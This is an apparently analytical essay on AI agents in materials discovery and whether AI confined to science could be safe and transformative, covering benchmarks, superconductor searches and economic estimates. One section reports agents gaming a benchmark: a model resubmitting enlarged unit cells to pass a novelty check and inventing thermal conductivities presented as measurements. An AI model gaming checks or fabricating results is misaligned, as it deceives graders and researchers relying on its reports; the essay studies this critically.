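Gemini has a model of human interests because its developers trained it on human-written text. A language model predicts such text better if it learns what the writers want, what they know and how they argue. It keeps that knowledge when a laboratory asks it about crystals. Training it only on scientific papers would not prevent it from learning about human interests, because papers also contain attempts to persuade referees and funders.

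Materials research is therefore beginning to use agents. Specialist models that don't process text still do many of the calculations, but some laboratories now let a language model choose which calculations to run and interpret the results.

### Why laboratories want research agents

Zhang and colleagues argue that autonomous discovery has powerful models but lacks a framework that connects them to better experimental results. A property predictor can't look up whether somebody has already made a compound, and an interatomic potential can't switch to a different simulation after a surprising result. People have usually done this work. A language model can take over much of it because papers, instructions, code and error messages are all text.

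Agents can also help more people use difficult software. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) announced a group of agents that carry out a complex simulation method from start to finish. The laboratory expects many more scientists to use the method as a result.

Radical AI links software and robots in a laboratory that can make and characterize more than 25 alloys a day, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*. The company's AI system can also read publications and form hypotheses. Joseph Krause, the chief executive, said that the system might be reading papers for the next experiment while instruments are still characterizing the last alloy.

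### ElementsClaw

*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent called ElementsClaw in unusual detail. The agent, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, Renmin University of China and other Chinese institutions, combines a language model with Elements, a specialist model of atoms with a billion parameters.

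Elements learned from 125 million arrangements of atoms, about 85 percent of them crystals and the rest molecules. The researchers trained it like a diffusion model on the stable arrangements and like an interatomic potential on the unstable ones. They then trained four versions of Elements further, each for one job:

- Elements-T predicts the critical temperature, below which a material superconducts.
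- Elements-C classifies a crystal as a superconductor or not.
- Elements-E predicts the energy that a program needs to calculate the energy above the hull.
- Elements-G generates a crystal structure for a given composition.

The language model calls these tools, reads papers and exchanges messages with the researchers. The search went through five steps:

1. Elements-T screened about 72,000 crystals from two databases and predicted a critical temperature above 4 kelvin (K) for 1,524 of them.
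2. GPT-5.4 read the papers on these candidates. After manual checks, the researchers had 158 known superconductors, 385 non-superconductors and 981 crystals without clear evidence.
3. ElementsClaw trained Elements-C on the 543 settled cases and applied it to the other 981. The results pointed to compounds of zirconium and rhenium with either hafnium or vanadium.
4. The system looked for promising compounds in these two families, partly by generating new structures, and the researchers made several of them.
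5. Elements-T and Elements-C screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU hours, or about 24 crystals a second on one processor. About 68,000 passed.

GPT-5.4 read the papers and found 66 superconductors that were missing from a standard database, SuperCon3D, but it also made errors. In three runs, it found 143, 144 and 145 of the 158 known superconductors, and combining the runs raised the total to 154. It missed most of the remaining four because the paper and the database described the same crystal with different unit cells. People checked every compound it identified as a superconductor.

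The paper's abstract lists four new superconductors:

| Compound | Where the candidate came from | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | The search of 2.4 million crystals | 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe₄ | Generated by Elements-G | 5.9 K |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | GNoME's data, but with a different structure | 3.5 K |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | A database of known structures | 2.5 K |

For Zr₄VRe₇, ElementsClaw predicted a hexagonal structure with lower energy than the one in GNoME's data, and X-ray measurements agreed with the prediction. Li and colleagues also report two more hafnium–zirconium–rhenium superconductors, at 5.9 and 5.7 K. One predicted superconductor, Zr₂VRe₃, formed as intended but showed only a trace of superconductivity, which the researchers attribute to magnetic vanadium atoms that the training data did not represent properly.

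Six successes in seven attempts is a good result, but it is weak evidence about the other 68,000 candidates, because all seven compounds are rich in rhenium and chemically close to known superconductors such as ZrRe₂. Elements-T had predicted that all 543 settled cases would superconduct above 4 K, but only 29 percent were superconductors. The researchers added Elements-C to remove such false positives, but they had only those 543 examples to train it on.

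The new materials' critical temperatures are also unlikely to make them useful. Mercury, by comparison, superconducts below about 4.2 K. Elements-T had predicted a critical temperature above 9 K for Zr₃ScRe₈, the best of the new compounds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training data, which come from standard DFT, are inadequate for the copper-oxide and iron-based families, which include materials with much higher critical temperatures.

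It is hard to tell how much the agent contributed. Screening 2.4 million crystals required two specialist models and two cutoffs (a critical temperature of 4 K and a confidence of 0.5), which a short script could apply. The researchers wrote the rules for toxicity and furnace temperature into the language model's instructions. They also guided it through many rounds of conversation and narrowed the last search to crystals that kept the rhenium framework of their earlier successes. They did not repeat the search with people making the agent's decisions, so their results don't show that the agent was necessary.

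### The same search with and without an agent

*MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) directly compared programs in a simulated crystal search. Each program proposed one crystal at a time and received its energy before choosing the next, up to a limit of 50. A proposal counted as a discovery if it was new and no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the convex hull. The researchers used 30 combinations of three, four or five metallic elements and ran each search five times.

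The best agent-free method was a fixed pipeline in which the crystal generator Chemeleon produced a batch of 1,024 structures and the interatomic potential MACE-MP-0 ranked them. The agent was a language model, GPT-5.1, that could call both tools, choose compositions, write structures itself and review all earlier results before deciding what to do next.

| Measure | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
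| Speed in reaching a given number of discoveries, relative to random search | 6.4 ± 0.5 | 5.4 ± 0.5 |
| Discoveries from a given number of tests, relative to random search | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.4 |
| Share of proposals that were discoveries | 39 percent | 40 percent |
| Different compositions among the discoveries | 19 | 10.6 |
| Different crystal symmetries among the discoveries | 3.3 | 10.4 |

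The pipeline and the agent performed about equally well overall. Each led on one of the relative measures, by a margin not much larger than the uncertainty. Both made about 20 discoveries per search, but the pipeline's discoveries covered more compositions and the agent's covered more types of structure.

Planning by a language model helped more when the search was harder. Its advantage grew as Malik and colleagues went from three elements to five, because the number of possible compositions rises steeply. Planning also held up better when they tightened the stability requirement to 0.01 eV per atom, where errors in the ranking potential matter more. In the larger systems, Chemeleon without a planner did worse than a language model that chose compositions for a generator that placed atoms at random.

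These results probably understate what an agent can do now, since OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.1. They may also understate what agent-free software can do. Apart from random choice, the only planner without a language model ignored the energies and picked the composition furthest from those already tried. The main comparison did not include a program that chooses by expected improvement. Such a program also adapts to earlier results, so part of the language model's advantage may come simply from doing the same.

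Nobody made the crystals, either. The proposals were evaluated with another interatomic potential, and Malik and colleagues warn that the generators and potentials share biases from the Materials Project that may make the task easier than real discovery.

### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs wants its agents to learn from real experiments. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME at Google DeepMind, founded the company in 2025. They announced an initial investment of $300 million, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*.

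The company's goal is to create "an AI scientist", according to its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). The founders wrote that intelligence is necessary for this but "not sufficient", because new knowledge comes from finding that an idea agrees with reality. Their plan therefore centers on autonomous laboratories, which are meant to supply data that exists nowhere else, including results from failed experiments, and to give the AI "the tools to act".

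In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, Cubuk said his company, Periodic Labs, aims to combine language models with theoretical and experimental physics, and named new superconductors as one goal. Its robots mix and heat powders to look for superconductors, magnets and heat shields, according to *Investing in Periodic Labs* by a16z, the company's lead investor.

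Fedus gave more of the reasoning in a podcast interview covered by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). He and Cubuk had noticed that GNoME used active learning but no language model, and they thought the two should be combined. Fedus also said that rewarding a model for answers people prefer teaches it style and intent but is a poor guide to correctness. He credited the progress of programming agents to longer reasoning combined with rewards that a computer can verify, such as code passing its tests. In materials science, experiments could serve the same purpose as those tests.

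This plan keeps one of the domain's safety advantages because rewards come from measurements, which an agent can't change by persuasion, so it has less reason to please a judge. Shah called such rewards feedback on results. The plan gives up another advantage because the agent starts out as a language model and the company is adding information about how scientists think. Fedus said that old data are nearly useless without the hypothesis behind the experiment and its intended purpose. To record this information, his team had scientists wear cameras, which the scientists disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. Training an agent on the outcomes of long projects would also create the conditions in which Shah and Bensinger expect goals to matter most.

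Public evidence that the approach works is still thin. In September 2026, the company released Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that interprets X-ray patterns and was further trained on data from the company's own laboratory. The company says Neon did better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but on a benchmark the company built, and 机器之心 notes that nobody else has reported the result.

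### Material Discovery Bench

Discovered Materials, a start-up that searches for new materials for the chip industry, has tested how language-model agents behave when they run a long search themselves. Its *Material Discovery Bench* covered seven models in August 2026, and the company may have added newer ones since. The agents had to find an electrical insulator that conducts heat well. Chipmakers want to stack memory directly on top of processors, which would save energy by shortening the distance data travel, but the insulators in today's chips trap too much heat.

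A successful material had to meet all of these targets:

| Property | Target |
|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity | Above 20 watts per meter per kelvin |
| Dielectric constant, a measure of response to an electric field | Below 10 |
| Young's modulus | At least 20 GPa |
| Shear modulus, or stiffness against sliding | At least 6 GPa |
| Dynamical stability | Does not collapse under small vibrations |

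Supporters of confinement recommend targets like these. People turned a commercial need into numbers, and a program can calculate all of them.

All seven models found materials that met the targets in calculations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.0 such materials per run, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest average, 1.3. Each run used between 30 million and 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Altogether, the company counts more than 500 previously unknown materials.

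The company also asked for a recipe to make each material as a thin film. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the only plausible recipe, meaning only that a reviewer would attempt it, and the company was still trying to make the material. Critical flaws appeared in 81 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes, 96 percent of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 100 percent of those from Kimi K3. Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable way of forming the intended crystal, and some would have been dangerous to try.

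The exact count deserves some caution because a language model graded the recipes. It used criteria written by thin-film specialists, who also reviewed and calibrated its grading. A slightly too strict grader could have passed only one of several workable recipes, and a lenient one could have passed a recipe that will fail. The company also chose the task, the tools and the criteria. But the broad result agrees with the results of GNoME and the A-Lab, where proposing crystals was much easier than making new ones.

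### Reward hacking in the search for materials

Some of the models also gamed the scoring. In one earlier run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. A crystal is made of repeating cells, so two neighboring cells together describe the same crystal as one. The model kept submitting larger cells, and the company's novelty check accepted them as different materials. Claude Opus 5 did the same 10 times in one run.

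In another run, Claude Fable 5 invented thermal conductivities for 15 submissions in a row, although the instructions asked for measured values only and warned that the grader would recompute them. A table the model wrote during a run marks one conductivity as "never measured", so its notes distinguished estimates from measurements. Discovered Materials reports less reward hacking in OpenAI's models but describes them becoming confused or agitated in long runs.

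A program can easily prevent the duplicates by reducing each crystal to its smallest repeating cell before comparing it with the others, as Malik and colleagues' program does. Removing human text from the training data would not remove the reward for duplicates, and producing them required no knowledge of people. An ordinary crystal generator rewarded for novelty under the same faulty check could also learn to produce larger cells, because the check would count them as new.

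The invented conductivities are more worrying because they were false statements to whoever relied on the submissions. An agent that can enter a guess instead of running a slow simulation can present the guess as a simulated result, whereas an interatomic potential can only be wrong about the conductivity. If guesses earned the same reward as simulated results, even an agent trained without human text might learn to enter them, and it would mislead its graders without knowing they existed. Knowledge of people would make the deception more dangerous, because the agent could work out which numbers a reviewer would believe and which nobody would check.

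The benchmark therefore shows that a task without people in it is not enough to make an AI system honest. It does not refute STEM AI, because these models were not trained only on science. Their conduct might come from the human text they learned from, from later training on rewards, or from the pressure of a long task with a score, and the benchmark can't separate these causes. The networks that learned to plan in Sokoban are more relevant to what training without people can produce, but they had no grader to mislead.

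Malik and colleagues point out that researchers could use their simulated search for reinforcement learning over the whole discovery loop. For a more direct test, researchers could use it to train a network from scratch, without any text, and deliberately include a faulty novelty check and an option to report a guess as a calculation. If the network learned to exploit both, that would show that this kind of misconduct can arise without people in the training data. If it exploited them much less than a language model with the same rewards, that would be the first experimental support for confinement in this field.

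### What laboratories would lose without research agents

Without an agent, people plan the project and use specialist models as tools. How much extra work this takes depends on which of the agent's jobs they have to take over.

Laboratories seem to lose little by choosing which crystals to calculate without an agent, since the fixed pipeline did about as well as the agent overall. They would probably lose more in searches with five or more elements or strict stability requirements, though better statistical planners and more DFT calculations might make up some of the difference.

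Reading takes people much longer. If a researcher needed half an hour for each of the 1,524 candidates in the ElementsClaw search, the job would take about 19 working weeks. That is feasible for one project but not for a system that repeats the reading whenever its predictions change. Without the reading, the researchers would have missed the 66 superconductors that were absent from SuperCon3D and would have had no labels for Elements-C.

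A laboratory could reduce this drawback by using a language model only to read papers and record in a table whether each compound superconducts and at what temperature. People would check the entries, and specialist models would do the rest of the work. Kumar and Garrabrant's condition would still rule this out, since a system with a model of people would be helping to specify the task. But the language model could affect the search only through entries that people can compare with the original papers. It would not choose experiments, control equipment or receive a reward for the outcome.

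People may fall behind most in interpreting experiments. Fedus said that even Periodic's first small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists and engineers could understand, and that they asked for help. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* argues more generally that robots and language-model tools together remove the human bottleneck in some kinds of research. Narrow networks can do some of the interpretation, and the A-Lab used one to identify compounds from X-ray patterns. But these networks can't explain why a result contradicts an older paper or suggest an experiment that would resolve the contradiction.

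Laboratories that give up agents would therefore lose little in the search for stable crystals but considerably more in the work around it. Nobody has measured how much agents help with that work in a real laboratory. Companies such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI have raised large sums on the expectation that the help is substantial, so they are unlikely to give up agents voluntarily for the sake of safety.

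## Whether new materials alone would be transformative

Developers who confine AI to materials give up little only if new materials could be transformative by themselves, either economically or strategically. A technology is economically transformative if it changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, and strategically transformative if it changes who holds decisive power.

A technology can give one country a strategic advantage without transforming the economy, and vice versa. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, well under 1 percent of what the United States produced during the war, and yielded almost nothing that anyone could sell, but for four years the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. Electric motors changed how factories were organized throughout the industrial world without giving any country dominance over the others.

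### Gains from purely technical problems

Hubinger thought performance competitiveness might be one of the biggest obstacles for STEM AI, since a system that can only do science cannot run a company or teach a class. But he thought using it on some purely technical problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major diseases. Developers who want advanced AI for benefits like these might be satisfied with STEM AI. The gains could also lead to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could not resist it. Whoever holds that advantage could then invest heavily in aligning more general AI.

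Hubinger did not estimate how large the gains would be, and his examples are more ambitious than most materials research. A better alloy or battery cathode is a much smaller advance than a general ability to build things from molecules.

Garrabrant, in his conversation with Shah, gave a small but non-negligible probability that people could "save the world" with systems that don't model humans. He combined three claims: that developers can build a general AI that only solves physics problems, that this would be safer, and that it would be enough. He thought the combination was likely enough to deserve a lot of attention, but Shah disagreed somewhat with all three claims. Since physics covers far more than new materials, the chance that materials alone would be enough must be lower.

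The economic claim has better historical support. In 1909, Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen using osmium, a metal too rare for industrial use. Alwin Mittasch's group at the chemical company BASF then tested thousands of catalysts and found that iron with small amounts of added oxides worked well enough. BASF opened its first ammonia factory in 1913. By common estimates, fertilizer made this way now feeds almost half of the world's people. Ammonia also mattered strategically, because it let Germany keep making explosives in the First World War after a blockade cut off its nitrate imports.

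Semiconductors changed the economy even more broadly. Bell Labs built the first transistor from germanium in 1947, and silicon later made it possible to put billions of transistors on one chip.

But neither material did this alone. The ammonia process also needed reactors that could hold hot, compressed hydrogen, which weakens ordinary steel. BASF's engineers had to invent them. Silicon chips needed new ways to purify crystals and print circuits, and would have been of little use without software. A perfect crystal finder could have given BASF its catalyst sooner, but the company would still have needed the reactors.

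### The time from laboratory to market

Haber's process went from demonstration to a working factory in four years, which was unusually fast. Farmers already bought nitrogen fertilizer, so BASF did not have to find a use for its product. Lithium-ion batteries took longer. John Goodenough's group identified lithium cobalt oxide as a cathode in 1980, and Sony began selling batteries that used it in 1991.

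Rock-Torcivia writes that a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years, most of it spent on processing and manufacturing. Joseph Krause of Radical AI told her that this stage is the field's biggest bottleneck because the know-how takes so long to develop. His company had not reached that stage by January 2026. He hopes that, with automation, the company will eventually need only a couple of weeks to discover a material and test whether it can be manufactured.

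The length of the later stages limits what faster discovery can achieve. If discovery takes up a fraction d of the total time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − d) + d/k].

Suppose a battery material takes three years to discover and twelve more to test, certify and produce in bulk, so that d, discovery's share of the total time, is 0.2. Even if AI makes discovery instantaneous, the process still takes twelve years and is only 1.25 times faster. More candidates could raise the number of new materials each year, but only if there are enough engineers and factories to develop them.

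High-temperature superconductors show how long the later stages can take. Research on copper oxides began in 1986 and soon produced YBCO, which superconducts below 93 K and can therefore be cooled with cheap liquid nitrogen. Four decades later, utilities use such materials in only a few short power cables. The compounds are brittle ceramics, and turning them into long, flexible wires is expensive.

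### Superconductors below 1 kelvin

AI-led discovery had produced far more predictions than useful materials by late 2026. Of two of the best-known projects, GNoME produced a very long list of crystals and the A-Lab produced a few dozen powders. According to *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a skeptical post on the forum LessWrong, no new material has emerged from GNoME as far as its author knows. This is plausible if it means materials now in use, but laboratories have made hundreds of the crystals on the list. The post also argues that the best-funded start-ups underrate the shortage of experimental data, but it infers this from the mix of jobs they advertise, which is weak evidence of what they believe.

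Two superconductors announced by an international team illustrate what works and what is still missing. Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh K. P. and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, combined machine-learning screening with quantum calculations to pick the compounds. In both, ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a flat pattern of triangles joined at their corners. Electrons in such a lattice can form flat bands, in which their energy hardly changes with their momentum. They then move slowly and affect one another more strongly, which can favor superconductivity. A group at Rice University made the compounds, and measurements confirmed that both superconduct throughout the material. *YRu3B2* (2025), a preprint from the same month and apparently from a separate group, also describes that compound as a superconductor.

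The practical value is close to zero. The Polish technology site Chip.pl gives the critical temperatures as about 0.81 K for the yttrium compound and 0.95 K for the lutetium one. Mercury's is more than four times as high. Room temperature is about 300 times as high, and physicists do not know whether any material can superconduct at room temperature and ordinary pressure.

The result is more impressive as a test of prediction. Päivi Törmä, who leads the SuperC consortium behind the work, says in SciTechDaily's *The Search for Room Temperature Superconductors Just Got a Huge AI Boost* that researchers have found more than 7,000 superconductors, mostly by luck, and have predicted only about 20 from theory. Two more successful predictions are a substantial addition to those 20. SuperC wants to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033, but the two new compounds don't show that the same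 method will find superconductors that work at temperatures hundreds of times higher, where the known mechanisms of superconductivity may not be enough.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government is funding a wider test of AI in science through the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration announced in November 2025. Rock-Torcivia reports that the program aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That would require growth of about 7 percent a year. The program also has strategic aims, including energy dominance and national security.

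One of its grants supports a search for superconductors at Tulane University. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the $5 billion program chose 278 awardees in July 2026 and turned down roughly 5,000 other applicants. The physicist Jianwei Sun and his team received $750,000 for nine months and could get up to $15 million in a second phase. They will use AI to search databases for existing compounds that nobody has tested for superconductivity. They will then narrow the list with simulations and make and test the best candidates, with further study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

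This plan largely avoids the problem of synthesizability, because earlier chemists have shown that the compounds can exist. It also limits the search to materials that interested those chemists for other reasons. The team hopes to have at least a handful of new superconductors by March 2027. Sun compares finding a high-temperature superconductor to the start of the Copper Age or the Iron Age, but the first phase would count as a success even if all the new compounds superconducted only at extremely low temperatures.

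Past claims of this kind are a reason for some caution. In 2023, researchers in South Korea announced a room-temperature superconductor. The news excited investors as well as physicists, but other laboratories could not reproduce the result.

### The claim of 44 percent more materials

Individual discoveries cannot show how much AI speeds up research, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have found without it. An experiment could measure the effect, and for several months in 2024 and 2025 many people believed that an economics student at MIT had reported one.

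Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, claimed to have data on 1,018 scientists at a large US company. The company had supposedly given teams an AI tool in random order, in three waves from May 2022. The tool proposed compounds with requested properties, and the scientists chose which ones to test. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents, and produced 17 percent more product prototypes using new materials. The most productive tenth of scientists reportedly increased their output by 81 percent, while the bottom third gained little because they wasted time on bad suggestions.

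The paper became well known before any journal had published it. Its acknowledgments thanked the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, who had both praised it in the press. They later came to doubt the paper and took their concerns to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence" in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked the website hosting the preprint to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

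MIT did not publish the outcome of the review, citing student privacy law. A blog post, *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, argues that the data were probably invented, which MIT has not said. Some of its reasons concern materials science. Few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and the researchers in the paper were spread almost evenly over fields as different as metals and biomaterials. The paper also applied a single measure of novelty to all these fields, although alloys differ from one another in different ways than polymers do. It judged a material's quality by how close its properties came to target values, whereas companies often care more about durability, price and ease of manufacture.

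The 44 percent figure has continued to circulate since MIT disavowed the paper. In January 2026, eight months after MIT's statement, Rock-Torcivia wrote that AI-assisted researchers were making 44 percent more material discoveries than traditional methods produce. She credited the market-research firm Cypris and did not mention the MIT paper. The number is identical and the wording is very close, so the claim probably comes from the disavowed study, though only Cypris's source could confirm it. In the same sentence, she suggested that AI could cut development from 10–20 years to one or two in some cases, a forecast that deserves similar caution.

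Toner-Rodgers had called his results the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real industrial research. Without those results, estimates of the effect in materials science depend mostly on individual projects and on companies' descriptions of their own work.

### How much a cheaper input adds to output

Another approach is to assume that the search succeeds and ask what the result would be worth. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an idealized competitive economy, a small improvement in one input raises total output by approximately

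(spending on the input ÷ GDP) × (proportional saving).

A cheap room-temperature superconductor could reduce the electricity lost in American power lines. According to the US Energy Information Administration, customers spent about $490 billion on electricity in 2023, or 1.8 percent of GDP, and about 5 percent of electricity is lost on the way to them. Eliminating all of this loss would save about $25 billion a year, or 0.09 percent of GDP. Replacing every power line with the superconductor would save less, because transformers cause some of the losses and the new lines would cost money.

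The same rule gives rough values for other improvements. The figure for chips uses the Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate of about $630 billion in sales for 2024, which was nearly 0.6 percent of world output.

| Improvement | Share of output | Saving | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless power lines in the US | 1.8 percent | 5 percent | 0.09 percent |
| US electricity at half the price | 1.8 percent | 50 percent | 0.9 percent |
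| Computer chips at half the price, worldwide | 0.6 percent | 50 percent | 0.3 percent |

The industrial revolution eventually raised growth in Britain's output per person from close to zero to about 1 percent a year. To add 1 percentage point to annual US growth, materials scientists would have to deliver about eleven improvements a year, each as valuable as lossless power lines.

The rule leaves out new products and uses, which is a serious omission. In 1947, an economist who treated the transistor as a cheaper radio tube would have predicted a very small gain, because radio tubes were a very small part of the economy. When the price of an input falls a long way, the gain depends on how spending on it changes during the fall:

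ln(new output ÷ old output) ≈ average share × ln(old price ÷ new price).

Suppose the price of computing falls a thousandfold, so that the last term is about 6.9. If computing stays at 0.1 percent of the economy, output rises by only 0.7 percent. If new uses raise its share steadily from 0.1 to 3 percent as the logarithm of the price falls, the average share is 1.55 percent and output rises by about 11 percent. If electricity became free but nobody found more uses for it, the economy would save at most the 1.8 percent now spent on it.

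A room-temperature superconductor would have new uses. Daniel Straus, a chemist on the Tulane team, says that utilities could build nuclear power plants far from where people live and send the electricity long distances with very little loss. Other possibilities include smaller motors, levitating trains and medical scanners that need no liquid helium. Törmä expects that using such a material in computers and data centers could greatly reduce the world's energy consumption. Because of these uses, 0.09 percent is too low an estimate of the material's total value. But they would have to create enormous new industries to have an effect anywhere near that of the industrial revolution, and the material might still be too brittle or costly for most of these uses.

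### Research and broad automation

Acemoglu applied Hulten's rule to AI as a whole in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that over ten years AI would take over or assist with tasks worth 4.6 percent of the economy and cut their cost by an average of 14.4 percent, for a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent. He left out new scientific discoveries because he did not expect large effects from them within ten years. Toner-Rodgers presented his results as a sign that such estimates might be incomplete. His paper has been disavowed and no longer counts as evidence, but discoveries could still matter over longer periods. Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks may also now be too low, since AI agents can do far more work than the systems he had in mind.

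In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argue that AI will create more value by automating ordinary work than by doing research. They point out that deliberate research explains only a modest part of productivity growth, and that much of the rest comes from giving workers more and better equipment. They also argue that an AI able to take over a researcher's whole job would need so many skills that it could do most other jobs too, so companies would earn more by using it throughout the economy than by limiting it to research.

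A simple comparison supports them. Pay for work makes up roughly 60 percent of US income. If AI halved the cost of one tenth of that work, the gain under Hulten's rule would be about 3 percent of GDP, more than 30 times the gain from lossless power lines.

But a discovery can keep producing benefits for a long time, and other inventors can build on it. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that a dollar spent on research and development brings society several dollars in benefits. A company captures only part of this, so its revenue from a new material understates the material's value to society. Faster research could also speed up later research, an effect that Hulten's rule leaves out.

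How much new materials alone could change depends on bottlenecks. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have argued that things that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however fast everything else gets better. A confined AI could design an excellent magnet for wind turbines, but a general AI could also help with permits, grid connections and construction. Companies would therefore still have a strong commercial reason to build general systems, even if a materials AI were very successful.

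### Atomically precise manufacturing

The strategic case depends less on how large an input is in today's economy. Its boldest version is atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler set out in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). In outline, a machine would build an object by repeating four steps:

1. A molecular tool picks up a small reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms.
2. A mechanical arm moves the tool to the right place on the object, with an error smaller than the width of an atom.
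3. The fragment bonds to the object more strongly than to the tool, so it stays behind when the arm withdraws.
4. The tool collects another fragment.

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. If one arm could place a million atoms a second, making a gram in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms. Nobody could make that many arms one by one, so a factory would need machines that help to make more machines. Starting from a single arm, 44 doublings would be enough, which would take about six weeks at one doubling a day. If all this worked, a country or company with a lead of a few months could produce computers and weapons faster than any rival, which would be transformative in the strategic sense and probably in the economic one.

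The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought it could not work. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, he argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling all the atoms around it. He said there was no room near the reaction for that many mechanical fingers, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that enzymes and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins already bring molecules together in precise positions. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon.

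In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council took a middle position, concluding that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems from theory and recommending experiments. Researchers can move single atoms. A team at IBM spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, but the atoms rested on a very cold surface and did not form strong bonds. Nobody has since built anything like Drexler's factory.

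A confined AI could help to settle the dispute, because a quantum calculation can estimate whether one fragment will bond where the designer wants it. But designing a whole factory would require thousands of interdependent decisions and probably years of experiments, and these are the conditions in which Shah and Bensinger expect AI systems to develop goals. The project with the greatest strategic promise would therefore also be the one in which AI is hardest to keep confined.

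People would also have to decide what to do with the factory, a question Kumar and Garrabrant raised. A system with no information about people could not help them answer it. The owners might use their lead to make AI safer, as Hubinger hoped, or use it against their rivals.

### Materials for faster chips

Hubinger also warned that success could make the world more dangerous. STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot be used for alignment research, because its safety depends on it not reasoning about people, including how to align AI with them. It would improve technology but not our understanding of alignment. If the new technology made advanced AI easier to build, somebody could build an unsafe system sooner.

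He suggested that developers might reduce this risk by concentrating on applications that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer). He was unsure whether this was possible or would help. Emulation would also put a very detailed model of a person back into the project.

Better chips are the most immediate example of what he feared. Discovered Materials' benchmark is a search for better chip insulators, and chips are among the aims of Google DeepMind's planned laboratory. Törmä hopes for superconducting data centers, which would use less energy. That would be good for the climate, but it would also make AI cheaper to train and run.

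One such improvement would probably not matter much. If a new insulator cut the cost of computing by 30 percent, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 1.4 times as much computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the gain would equal about three months of that growth. But a very capable materials AI might find many improvements, and seven of this size would multiply the computing power the developer could buy by about 12.

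Developers could work on other materials, such as those for battery cathodes or magnets, and avoid chip materials. The two groups would overlap, because an insulator that carries heat away from a processor could also be useful in electric cars. DFT works as well for chip materials as for any others, so developers would have to avoid them by choice. The companies and governments that pay for the research would make that choice, and many of them want faster chips.
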